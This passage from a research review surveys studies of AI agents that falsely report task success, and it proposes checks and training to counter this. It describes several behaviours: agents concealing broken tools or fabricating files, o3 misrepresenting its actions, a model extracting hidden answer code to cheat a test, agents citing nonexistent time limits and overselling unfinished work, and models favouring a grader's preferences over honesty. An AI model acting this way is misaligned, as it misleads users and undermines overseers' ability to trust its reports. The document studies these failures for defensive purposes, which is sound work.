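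The detectors also do worse in settings they weren't trained on. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on shop tasks, or the reverse, their scores fell to about 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the simplest detector's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. Advani also rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, which changed both the detectors' and the judges' verdicts in roughly 20–25% of cases.

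On AppWorld, the detectors were given only the sequence of app calls, and the best scored 0.95. Agents that falsely claimed success had often read data repeatedly without changing anything, while those that admitted failure had often retried the same change several times. Because the sample contained no real successes, this score doesn't show how well the detector would distinguish false claims of success from true ones.

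### Claimed success and success checked by hand

In software analysis, an agent can easily claim success falsely, because a program can run without errors and produce nothing useful. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) gave agents 35 tasks, each of which required installing an analysis tool and applying it to a real software project. The researchers ran every combination of four agent designs and four models three times and recorded how often the agent claimed success. They then checked one of the three runs by hand for evidence that the tool had analysed the project.

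| Agent design | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 73% → 9% | 98% → 6% | 49% → 3% | 93% → 23% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 100% → 9% | 100% → 20% | 100% → 57% | 87% → 63% |
| ExecutionAgent | 30% → 40% | 63% → 54% | 50% → 57% | 86% → 77% |
| AnalysisAgent | 77% → 54% | 97% → 75% | 94% → 91% | 97% → 94% |

In each cell, the first number is the share of tasks the agent claimed to have completed and the second is the verified share. With GPT-5-nano, Mini-SWE-Agent claimed success on every task but succeeded on 9%. Some agents stopped after displaying the tool's help page, and others ran the tool on a tiny example instead of the project. Bouzenia and colleagues' own agent, AnalysisAgent, has an internal check on its output, and its claims were usually closer to the verified results.

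In two of the ExecutionAgent cells, the verified share is higher than the claimed share. The claimed shares are averages over three runs, while the verified shares come from one, so variation between runs could explain this. Agents can also understate success. In one run, Mini-SWE-Agent produced a correct analysis, but an outdated status message led it to treat the run as a failure.

Agents make similar mistakes when a question has several conditions. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that search agents frequently believed they had finished when some conditions were unchecked or violated, a failure the researchers call "illusory completion". An agent that wrongly reports it has finished may therefore be reporting what it believes.

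*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases with a limit of 150 actions. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent called its finish tool while required work remained, and 21% reached the limit. Two reviewers labelled the agents' closing summaries without knowing the results. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not achieved every required outcome.

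### Tasks the agent cannot complete

Researchers can also make a task impossible and see whether the agent admits that it failed. Guo and colleagues did this with 200 tasks and 11 models, mostly from 2025. They broke tools or asked for files that did not exist, but did not explicitly pressure the agents to lie. A judge model, GPT-5, counted a response as honest if the agent disclosed the problem or gave any hint that its material was invented.

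| Obstacle | Behaviour counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files is broken | Answers without disclosing this | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file does not contain the answer | Answers without disclosing this | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| There is no tool for downloading a file | Does not report the failed download | 72.1% | 30.0–97.5% |
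| The file to download does not exist | Does not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0.0–82.5% |

Some agents went further and created the missing file themselves. On average, they did this without disclosing it in 22% of tasks with no download tool and 45% of tasks where the requested file did not exist. GPT-5 often created files too, but when the requested file did not exist, it always labelled its version as synthetic, so its rate of undisclosed fabrication in those tasks was 0%.

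Many of the file-reading tasks required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from several options, which left little room to say that the file would not open. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of failures that went undisclosed fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. In a separate test, instructions not to guess and to report any problems reduced it from 64–83% to 25–50%.

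These rates apply only when something has gone wrong. If one task in 20 involves a broken tool and an agent conceals the problem in 60% of those cases, it would mislead the user in this way on 3% of all tasks.

### Evidence from real use

Benchmark designers choose which tasks to include, so records of ordinary work are a useful comparison. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. A language model searched the conversations for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Human reviewers checked a sample of the episodes it found and judged 93% of them to be genuine.

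Tang and colleagues found 16,118 disagreements between developers and agents, and 22.58% of them, or about 3,640, involved an inaccurate report by the agent. In a typical case, the agent said that a feature worked and the developer immediately replied that it did not. At most 18% of sessions contained one of these 3,640 disagreements, and the figure would be that high only if each came from a different session.

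The true number of inaccurate reports could be much higher, because the study counts only those that a developer noticed and mentioned. The sessions also come only from developers who made their logs public.

Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so inaccurate reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The increase in share was not statistically significant for code editors or command-line agents when each was analyzed separately. Inaccurate reports are more common among command-line episodes, and command-line sessions were concentrated late in the period, which may explain part of the increase.

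Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 16,586 public bug reports about AI coding tools for *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) and confirmed 547 safety failures. Misleading completion claims were frequent among the most severe failures. These cases show how serious such claims can be, but they can't show how often agents make them, because people tend to report bugs that have caused them trouble.

AI companies also check their own models for false claims and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its 2026 cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5. They add that Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the unwanted behaviours in coding traffic in its card for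 GPT-5.6.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Averaging these percentages would be meaningless, because each one is a share of something different:

| Source | Misstatement counted | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaims and undisclosed gaps | Incomplete file reviews | 80.4% |
| Advani, AppWorld | False "success" status | Failures with a recorded status, two agent designs | 75.8% |
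| Guo and colleagues | Undisclosed tool failure | Tasks with a broken file reader | 62.5% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | False claim in the closing message | Failures | 36% |
| *BABA-Bench* | Clear claim without all required outcomes | Clear completion claims | 32% |
| Tang and colleagues | Any inaccurate report by the agent | Episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% |

The rate of false success reports can vary greatly with the denominator. On tau2-bench, agents falsely reported success in 36% of failed runs but only 6% of all runs, because they usually succeeded. In *BABA-Bench*, the same 233 false claims are 32% of completion claims and 22% of incomplete runs.

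*DecepEval* (2026) compared neutral instructions with ones that pushed the agent towards a misleading report, for example by warning that an honest report of unfinished code would bring an immediate penalty. Agents deceived more often under pressure in all three kinds of task, so an average over both conditions would depend on how many runs of each the researchers included.

On tau2-bench, about 7% of agents' claims to have completed a task are false, assuming every successful run also ended with such a claim. The rate is 32% in *BABA-Bench* and 91% for Mini-SWE-Agent with GPT-5-nano. These rates vary so much because the tasks, models and harnesses differ.

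The studies also used different stopping rules. Agents in OverclaimBench always stopped by choice, *BABA-Bench* allowed 150 actions, and Bouzenia and colleagues ended runs at 120 cycles, $2 or five hours. None of these studies gave the same agent the same tasks under different rules, so they can't show whether a stopping rule affects the accuracy of reports.

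## Why claiming success can pay better than admitting failure

The rates in these studies show how often agents misreport their work, but not why. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a program, a model or a person) scores each attempt. A grader that can't distinguish a finished task from one that only looks finished rewards both equally, so it can teach a model to claim success even if nobody intended that. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows when this happens.

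### When a false claim pays

Suppose an agent reaches the end of a run with the task undone. A completion claim that the grader accepts earns 1, and an honest admission of failure earns r. The grader detects a false claim with probability d, in which case the agent loses L. A false claim is then worth (1 − d) − dL on average, which equals 1 − d(1 + L). It pays better than an admission when

d < (1 − r) / (1 + L)

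With r = 0.3 and L = 1, falsely claiming success earns more reward on average than admitting failure if the grader catches fewer than 35% of false claims. The table shows this threshold for other values of r and L.

| Credit for admitting failure (r) | No penalty (L = 0) | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 35% | 17.5% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 10% |

An ordinary pass-or-fail score corresponds to the first cell. Admitting failure earns no points and a false claim of success carries no penalty, so false claims score higher on average than admissions unless the grader catches every one.

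The formula describes what training reinforces. Training can push an agent towards false claims even if the agent doesn't know d or plan to deceive anyone.

Often the agent isn't sure whether it has succeeded. If it has completed the task with probability b, an unqualified claim of success pays when

b > 1 − (1 − r) / [d(1 + L)]

With r = 0.3, L = 1 and a grader that catches half of all false claims, this threshold is 30%. An agent that is 60% sure it has failed would still do better to claim success, so this kind of scoring gives it a reason to report success confidently despite real doubt. The grader would have to catch 70% of false claims to raise the threshold to 50%.

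### Credit for honesty can reduce effort

Raising r makes honesty more attractive, but it also makes giving up more attractive. Suppose an attempt at the task costs k and succeeds with probability s, and the agent admits failure if it does not succeed. Trying is worth s + (1 − s)r − k, while admitting failure at once is worth r. Trying therefore pays only when

s(1 − r) > k

With s = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the left side is 0.14 if r is 0.3, so the agent should try. If r is 0.6, the left side is 0.08, and the agent does better to admit failure without trying. But if a success is worth 1 to the user and a failure nothing, the attempt would have had an expected value of 0.2, twice k. Generous credit for honest failure can therefore lead agents to give up too early.

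Weak detection can also discourage effort. If the grader catches only 10% of false claims and L is 1, an agent that does no work and falsely claims success gets 0.8 on average. Trying the task first would add 0.04 on average, but the effort would subtract 0.1.

| False claims detected | Credit for admitting failure | Value of a false claim | Behaviour that pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.8 | Claim success without trying |
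| 30% | 0.3 | 0.4 | Try, then claim success regardless |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0 | Try, then report the result honestly |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0 | Admit failure without trying |

The agent will both attempt the task and report honestly only if r is higher than the value of a false claim but lower than 1 − k/s, which is 0.5 here. Such an r exists only if d(1 + L) is greater than k/s. With L = 1, the grader has to catch more than 25% of false claims. If a harder task lowers s to 0.125, the grader has to catch more than 40%. Hard tasks therefore need better detection or larger penalties, and more credit for honesty can't make up for a grader that rarely catches false claims.

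The first row resembles the agents in PaperBench that stopped early and claimed a full replication, although their behaviour could have had other causes.

### How stopping rules change the payoffs

Some harnesses let a run end only if the agent claims completion. An honest agent that can't finish the task then has to keep working until its budget runs out, so r falls to zero or lower. With L = 1, the detection threshold rises from 35% to at least 50%.

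Ryan Greenblatt describes a rule like this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. To keep agents from stopping early, he had the harness block an agent's exit until it wrote a set sentence saying roughly that it had completed the task and gone through a whole checklist. Agents sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. Greenblatt doesn't say how often, and he did not compare this harness with one that also accepted an admission of failure. The CRUX agents also had no option to abstain, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task), so agents without an honest exit do not always behave dishonestly.

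A minimum-effort requirement changes the detection threshold only if it applies differently to the two reports. If the harness sends the agent back to work after any early report, both options lose the same amount. But a harness may accept an early claim of success and send back only agents that admit failure. If an early admission leads to ten more steps, each with a penalty of 0.02, r falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the threshold rises from 35% to 45%.

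A budget limit can prevent an agent from completing a task, so that it must either falsely claim success or admit failure. A tighter limit does not change the threshold, but it causes more runs to reach this choice. Suppose a tighter limit reduces completed tasks from 70 to 40 per hundred, and the agent reports 36% of its failures as successes, as agents did on tau2-bench. False claims would double from about 11 to 22 per hundred tasks, although the agent would be no less honest than before. This applies only when the agent gets to write a report.

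An agent can also use a budget as an excuse. Greenblatt found that agents with a budget cited it as a reason to exit early, and that some cited time constraints that did not exist. He now suggests setting budgets higher than he would otherwise want. If a grader accepts such excuses, r rises and the agent has less reason to keep trying.

Limits during training may teach models to stop early, and could also teach them to make false claims. Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalised long runs or failed those that exceeded the context window. Suppose an agent that continues would complete the task 35% of the time and otherwise be cut off and score zero. If the grader catches 30% of false claims, claiming success now has an expected score of 0.4, compared with 0.35 for continuing and 0.3 for admitting failure, so training would favour an early false claim.

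No experiment described so far has tested whether stopping rules affect honesty, so that effect is an inference. The closest evidence is that agents disclosed more failures when Guo and colleagues removed a fixed answer format. This let the agents admit failure within their answer, but it did not change when or how a run could end. An agent may also tamper with a limit instead of misreporting its work, as OpenAI's o3 did in a safety test that The Decoder describes.

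### o3's false claims

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, said it had completed tasks that it hadn't, or invented past experiences.

OpenAI proposes that models can learn this behaviour during reinforcement learning. An attempt that convinces a fallible grader earns a high reward, even if the model's own reasoning shows it is unsure. In the terms used above, d is too low. OpenAI suggests the behaviour may also come from deceptive text in the material that models learn from before reinforcement learning.

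OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. By this measure, o3 was deceptive in 47% of responses on obstructed coding tasks, 61% when its browsing tools were broken, and 87% on questions about images that OpenAI had removed. In a sample of conversations representative of real use, a monitor that read o3's reasoning flagged about 4.8% of responses. The tests were designed to produce failures, which are less common in ordinary use.

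These rates show that o3 made false claims, but not that the reward caused them. OpenAI later rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks, and GPT-5 was deceptive much less often on the same tests. This is consistent with the reward having caused o3's false claims, but GPT-5 also differed from o3 in other ways.

Halstead and Westover, in an analysis on a personal website, point to a different stage of o3's training, called deliberative alignment. The model first learns from examples of reasoning that follows OpenAI's rules for its behaviour. A reward model then scores how well its outputs follow one of the rules, without seeing the reasoning behind them. If the model says it checked something in its reasoning, the reward model cannot tell whether it did.

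Halstead and Westover also found that the model tended to respond more truthfully when they removed a comment implying that the number 6,340,427 was prime. A misleading hint in the prompt can therefore contribute to a false claim, whatever the model learned in training.

### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it expects a grader to reward. They used checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

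The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and company leaders who demand honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only the preferences, so that the model could not simply imitate the behaviour of other AI systems.

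This method avoids two problems. A model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may recognise the test and change its behaviour. And if the documents had described only the grader's preferences, the model might have assumed that its developers shared them. Because the documents describe a grader and developers who want different things, the model's behaviour shows which one it follows.

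In the main honesty test, the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 runs per condition.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

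The late checkpoint was far more sensitive than the early one to what it believed about the grader. It broke its promise less often after reading the documents about rewarding honesty, but the documents about rewarding completion left the rate about the same as before it had read any. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises, possibly because both made honesty more prominent.

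In a second test, which was closer to self-reporting, the agent faced negative consequences unless it falsified figures in reports to a regulator. Again, the two sets of documents produced a small difference in the early checkpoint and a large one in the late checkpoint.

Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the model became more likely, on average across 14 coding tests, to side with the grader against users, developers or an invented EU law. Its preferences among the other three changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

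Rewarding a model for cheating can strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research had trained two open models to reward hack, and Højmark and colleagues applied the same method to both. On one choice of coding style, the training raised gpt-oss-120b's shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, but raised Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, notes that this difference matches Redwood's own view of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

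These experiments are the best evidence that honesty can depend on expected reward, because the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the reward and its behaviour changed accordingly. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the experiments do not show how the released o3 would behave. The documents also described situations much like the tests, and neither honesty test compared an agent's final report with the record of its run. It is unclear why the model follows the grader. As *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out, the results fit both a model that pursues a grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other goal.

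Tests may overstate a model's honesty if that honesty depends on who is grading. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how its behaviour would be graded. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, therefore could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in these tests than elsewhere.

### Apparent success on tasks that are hard to check

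Greenblatt thinks that current models have a fairly general drive to appear successful, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking". In his experience, it was strongest on large, difficult tasks that a program could not easily check. Opus 4.5 would skip the parts it was most likely to get wrong, then write a long list of what it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and leave out or downplay what it had not done.

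In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent added new versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, the agent said it had not.

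He suspects that reinforcement learning rewarded models for skipping parts where a failure would be obvious and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. A visible failure lowers the score, whereas the grader may never notice an omission. Models would then get a higher expected reward by staying silent about the parts that users most need to know about.

Reports written this way may also make detection less likely. Greenblatt found that a second model reviewing the work often accepted the first model's excuses, and that runs that involved cheating could look better to reviewers than runs that made more progress. Advani similarly found that confident closing messages raised AI judges' scores. The formula treats d as fixed, but if training rewards persuasive reports, d can fall as the model improves.

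Greenblatt bases his account mainly on his own experience and gives no counts. He often runs agents for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, where he expects these problems to be worse than in ordinary use. He has not seen Anthropic's models tell a clearly intentional lie, and he thinks the behaviour comes from learned habits and motivated reasoning rather than a plan. In April 2026 he gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks. In OverclaimBench, which tested newer models, most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

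### How much cheating can add to a score

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model can gain from undetected cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

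| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The highest figure is well beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

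A grader that missed every cheat would have credited GPT-5.6 Sol with tasks more than 20 times as long as a grader that caught them all would have. If developers used the grader that missed cheats in training, it would strongly reinforce cheating, particularly on long tasks, where succeeding honestly takes the most work.

An agent can cheat without overclaiming if it discloses the cheating. METR says the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and incidents that OpenAI shared, but it doesn't say how often. It also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the harness may be partly responsible.

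### Overclaiming without an incentive

An agent may write a false report out of habit. In training data, a message saying that all tests pass usually follows tests that did pass. A model could learn to end coding tasks with that message without learning that it must be true. Højmark and colleagues give a similar example from reward hacking, in which a model learns to always skip difficult tests without ever considering the grader.

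A habit of this kind should persist when the model's beliefs about the grader change. The early o3 checkpoint showed some persistence: it still broke its promise in 24% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Reward can also produce the habit, because training may reward a false claim until it becomes automatic. Telling the agent that honesty now earns more might then have little effect.

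Lost context may also explain some false reports. If the harness replaces an agent's history with a summary that omits a failed test, the agent may faithfully report what the summary contains. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 tended to leave work unfinished and oversell it near the end of its 200,000-token context window. With Opus 4.6, whose window was five times as large, the problem usually appeared later, at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. But when he asked an agent whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it had not, so the information was often still available. Lost context is also unlikely to explain most of the false reports in OverclaimBench, where all the files fit within every proprietary model's context window.

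The agent may also be wrong about whether it succeeded. In the earlier worked example, occasional false successes made nearly half of all completion claims false, even though dishonesty earned no reward. All these errors were overstatements, because the agent stopped as soon as it appeared to have succeeded. So when agents overstate their success more often than they understate it, that is not evidence of an incentive to overstate. Greenblatt says he can't tell how far a lack of ability explains many of his own examples.

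Error is a less convincing explanation for a false report when the agent clearly had the correct information. One of Greenblatt's agents ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the task was done, even though the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. When he later asked about the problem, the agent said that the script had failed.

Researchers could separate these explanations by copying the conversation, asking the agent neutral questions about its work in the copy, and then discarding it, as Zhang and colleagues did with search results. If the answers are as wrong as the report, the likely cause is error or lost context. If the answers are right but the report is wrong, the remaining explanations are habit and reward, and changing the reward the agent expects for honesty could help distinguish them.

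## Checking completion claims and rewarding honest failure

A harness can treat an agent's completion claim as a request to end the run and check the claim before accepting it. The agent can review its own work, a second model can read the report or the whole record of the run, or a test can check the resulting state.

### What each check can observe

| Check | What it can observe | Where it fails |
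|---|---|---|
| The agent's own review | The agent's history, except parts lost to summaries | It may repeat the mistake behind the claim |
| A second model that reads the report | Contradictions, and parts of the request that the report leaves out | It cannot tell a true statement from a plausible false one |
| A second model that sees the record | Which commands ran and what they returned | It may overlook evidence, and the record may not show the outcome |
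| A test of the resulting state | Whether the code works or the booking exists | It misses whatever the test does not cover, including how the agent got there |

Rerunning an agent's tests and reviewing the record of its work catch different problems. Suppose an agent repairs auth.ts and reports that all three tests pass, although one still fails. The agent might catch the error by rereading the output, but if it misread the output once, it may do so again. A model that reads only the report has nothing to check the claim against. A model with the record can find the failed test, and a harness that reruns the tests will detect the failure directly. But if the agent deleted the failing test, the remaining tests will pass, and only the record will show the deletion.

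An AI judge that sees the record of an agent's run can still reach the wrong verdict. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies the mistakes of AI judges that evaluated agents operating phone apps. Some judges relied on the last screenshot and missed evidence of success in earlier ones. Others accepted a partly finished task or overlooked a condition such as "cheapest". A judge can also miss a success when the app changes a setting without displaying the change. On customer-service tasks, confident closing messages misled judges even when they had the full record of the run.

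A judge may do better if it can also read the agent's private reasoning. When OpenAI tested how well monitors could infer properties of GPT-5's behaviour, those that read its reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and final outputs. But many developers can't read a model's full reasoning.

An agent's work can pass a test of the resulting state even if the agent broke the rules. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. In 27–78% of the benchmark's recorded successes, the agent had violated a procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check. An airline might accept the final booking but object to how the agent made it.

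### When a loop mistakes stagnation for progress

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested what happens when the evidence of success lies outside the record. Their agent edited a website to persuade more visitors to sign up. Simulated visitors responded to four properties of the site: the presence of a clear sign-up button, page size, the number of steps and text length. The researchers confirmed before each run that the agent had no network route to the simulator.

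Each run had six cycles. In each cycle the agent proposed a change, an evaluator accepted or rejected it, and the harness kept only accepted changes. Park and Choi used the same agent with three evaluators:

- **Self-judgement** accepted a change whenever the agent edited the files and gave a reason.
- **A separate judge**, a stronger model, read the pages, the proposed change and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups.
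- **External measurement** accepted a change only if the number of simulated sign-ups rose.

The false-progress rate is the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement. Park and Choi measured it on the sign-up task, where the metric was hidden from the agent and the judge, and on a second task with a visible specification. That specification had five requirements that anyone could check by reading the pages, such as an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text.

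| Evaluator | False progress, hidden metric | False progress, visible specification | Sign-ups at peak → end, hidden metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judgement | 0.56 | 0.50 | 95.0 → 76.7 |
| Separate judge | 0.44 | 0.00 | 100.0 → 86.7 |
| External measurement | 0, by definition | 0, by definition | 113.0 → 113.0 |

On the sign-up task, the agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, so its claims did not show which changes worked. In one self-judged run, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added text about other customers, an email field on the first page and a testimonial. These additions each sounded sensible but together reduced sign-ups to 91.

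The separate judge was more selective, but it still accepted four of ten harmful changes and rejected three of eight useful ones. With a visible specification, it accepted no useless changes. Park and Choi conclude that the judge erred because it lacked access to the result, not because it lacked ability. A second model that reads the conversation, as in Claude Code's goal feature, should therefore work better for a condition such as "every test passes" than for "customers like the new page".

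The judge also needs the relevant parts of the record. In an earlier version of the experiment, the harness cut off some of the judge's input, and the judge's false-progress rate on the visible specification was 0.17. The rate fell to zero after Park and Choi gave the judge the full text, the proposed change and its past verdicts.

This small pilot used one agent model, one task of each type and three runs per evaluator, and Park and Choi describe their paper as a preliminary draft. The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers programmed the visitors. If testimonials had attracted visitors, the judge's conventional ideas about web design would have been right more often.

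External measurement can also reward the wrong changes. Removing the site's email verification step raised simulated sign-ups by seven, but the judge rejected the change because it would add unverified accounts. The study counted this rejection as an error, although a real company might well agree with the judge. A rule that requires every change to raise the metric also blocks maintenance that leaves the metric unchanged and any plan that must lower the metric before raising it.

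Park and Choi began the study after observing an agent that ran for about six weeks on a real consumer website. The agent judged its own progress by whether it had produced a new analysis, and it accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Meanwhile, signs of real progress such as sign-ups and payments were zero or flat. This single case had no comparison group, so it can't show that self-judgement caused the stagnation.

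### Linking each claim to its evidence

Even when the record contains the evidence, a reviewer has to find it among hundreds of commands. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that organises the record around the agent's claims. The system runs alongside the agent and saves an unchanged copy of the session. A second model then groups related entries, such as a command and its output, and links them with labels. The label "produces" connects an action to a file it created, "checked_by" connects a change to its test, and "supports" connects evidence to a claim.

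In one demonstration, GPT-5.5 added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The function finds the shortest path that visits a given series of points in order. An entry for the agent's completion claim could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The function is finished and the tests pass |
| Produces | The new function, a later patch for missing points, and tests |
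| Checked_by, first run | Points visited in the right order, on two kinds of network |
| Checked_by, second run | Correct response when a point is missing |
| Source records | Links to the edits, commands and full test output |

The agent's final message mentioned only one passing test run. The entry shows what each run covered, so a reviewer can see that the agent tested the handling of missing points only after adding the later patch. The reviewer can also see what neither run tested.

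The saved records are reliable, but the second model can group them wrongly or draw a false link. Kim and colleagues therefore call the result an aid to review and keep the original records visible. They demonstrated LEDGER on two tasks but did not measure how accurate the links are or whether reviewers catch more false claims with it.

Missing evidence is particularly hard for a model to recognise. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) tested an automated system on 2,335 fact-checking claims. The system found 69% of the claims that lacked evidence, but only 53% of the claims it labelled as lacking evidence actually did. The claims covered subjects such as climate science, so the rates may differ for agents' reports. An agent's record has the advantage that a program can search it for a specific command or file.

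### Reports that separate finished work from unfinished work

Checking each claim can miss work that the agent never mentions. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the audited party cannot show that it is complete. Someone else has to list what the record should contain.

*ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) applies this idea to tests of AI agents. Researchers commit to a signed list of planned experiments before running them, so a missing result is visible. A program then marks each claim about the results as passed, invalid or inconclusive. It gave the expected verdict on all 11 faulty cases in one test and raised no false alarms on eight others. An "inconclusive" verdict is also useful for agents' reports, because a claim without evidence may still be true.

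A harness can apply the same principle by saving a list of the required work before the run. The final report has separate fields for what the agent completed, what it attempted, what it did not attempt and why it stopped. The harness fills these fields from its own records where it can. A self-chosen status is not enough, since some agents on AppWorld recorded "success" whenever they finished.

Suppose an agent has to check 100 files for security flaws and repair what it finds, with a limit of $20. The harness reserves $2 of this for the final report. After spending $18 the agent has opened 60 files, and the harness blocks any further work. In free prose, the agent might write, "I reviewed the code and fixed four security flaws." The structured report contains much more:

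| Field | Entry | Filled by |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 52 files read in full; 3 repairs that passed the tests | Harness |
| Attempted | 8 files read in part; 1 repair made after the last test run | Harness |
| Not attempted | 40 files, listed by name | Harness |
| Reason for stopping | The $18 available for work ran out | Harness |
| Findings | 4 flaws with repairs, 1 suspected flaw without one | Agent |

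The developer now knows to test the fourth repair, investigate the fifth flaw and arrange a review of the other 40 files. That review would cost about $12 at the same average of 30 cents per file. The unread files would contain about three more flaws if flaws were spread evenly, or probably fewer if the agent had started with the riskiest files. "60% complete" would be less useful than these entries, because the remaining files might be the longest or the most important.

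The harness can fill most of the table even if the agent crashes before writing its findings. The table has to include subagents' work, which may be in separate records. Smyth and colleagues had to collect these records before measuring which files an agent had touched, because the companies' harnesses store them differently.

The harness can confirm that a file's text reached the agent, but not that the agent examined it carefully. Agents in OverclaimBench missed some defects in lines they had seen, so "read in full" is a safer label than "reviewed".

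An agent can also track unfinished work during the run. *Omni-Decision* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a list of the evidence it still needs and uses the list to choose its next action. In one run, the list included finding the date of a scene in Fiji. If a budget limit interrupts such an agent, the entries still on the list show part of what is missing.

Structured reports are a reasonable design, but none of the studies described here compared them with free prose. The reports also need room for unexpected problems, because in tests by Guo and colleagues, a fixed answer format led agents to conceal more failures.

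### Rewarding agents for admitting failure

Checks at the end of a run don't change the agent's habits, but training can. Developers can give the agent tasks that it cannot complete and reward it for admitting this. Because the developers created the obstacle, the grader can mark any claim to have finished as false without examining the agent's work.

OpenAI used this method for the reasoning version of GPT-5, in three kinds of task:

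- **Coding tasks with an obstacle**, such as no network access or a task too large to finish.
- **Tasks with broken tools**, which were switched off or returned errors.
- **Requests with missing information**, such as a question about an image that was not there.

It then compared the share of deceptive responses from GPT-5 with the share from o3:

| Setting | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
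| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Conversations representative of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

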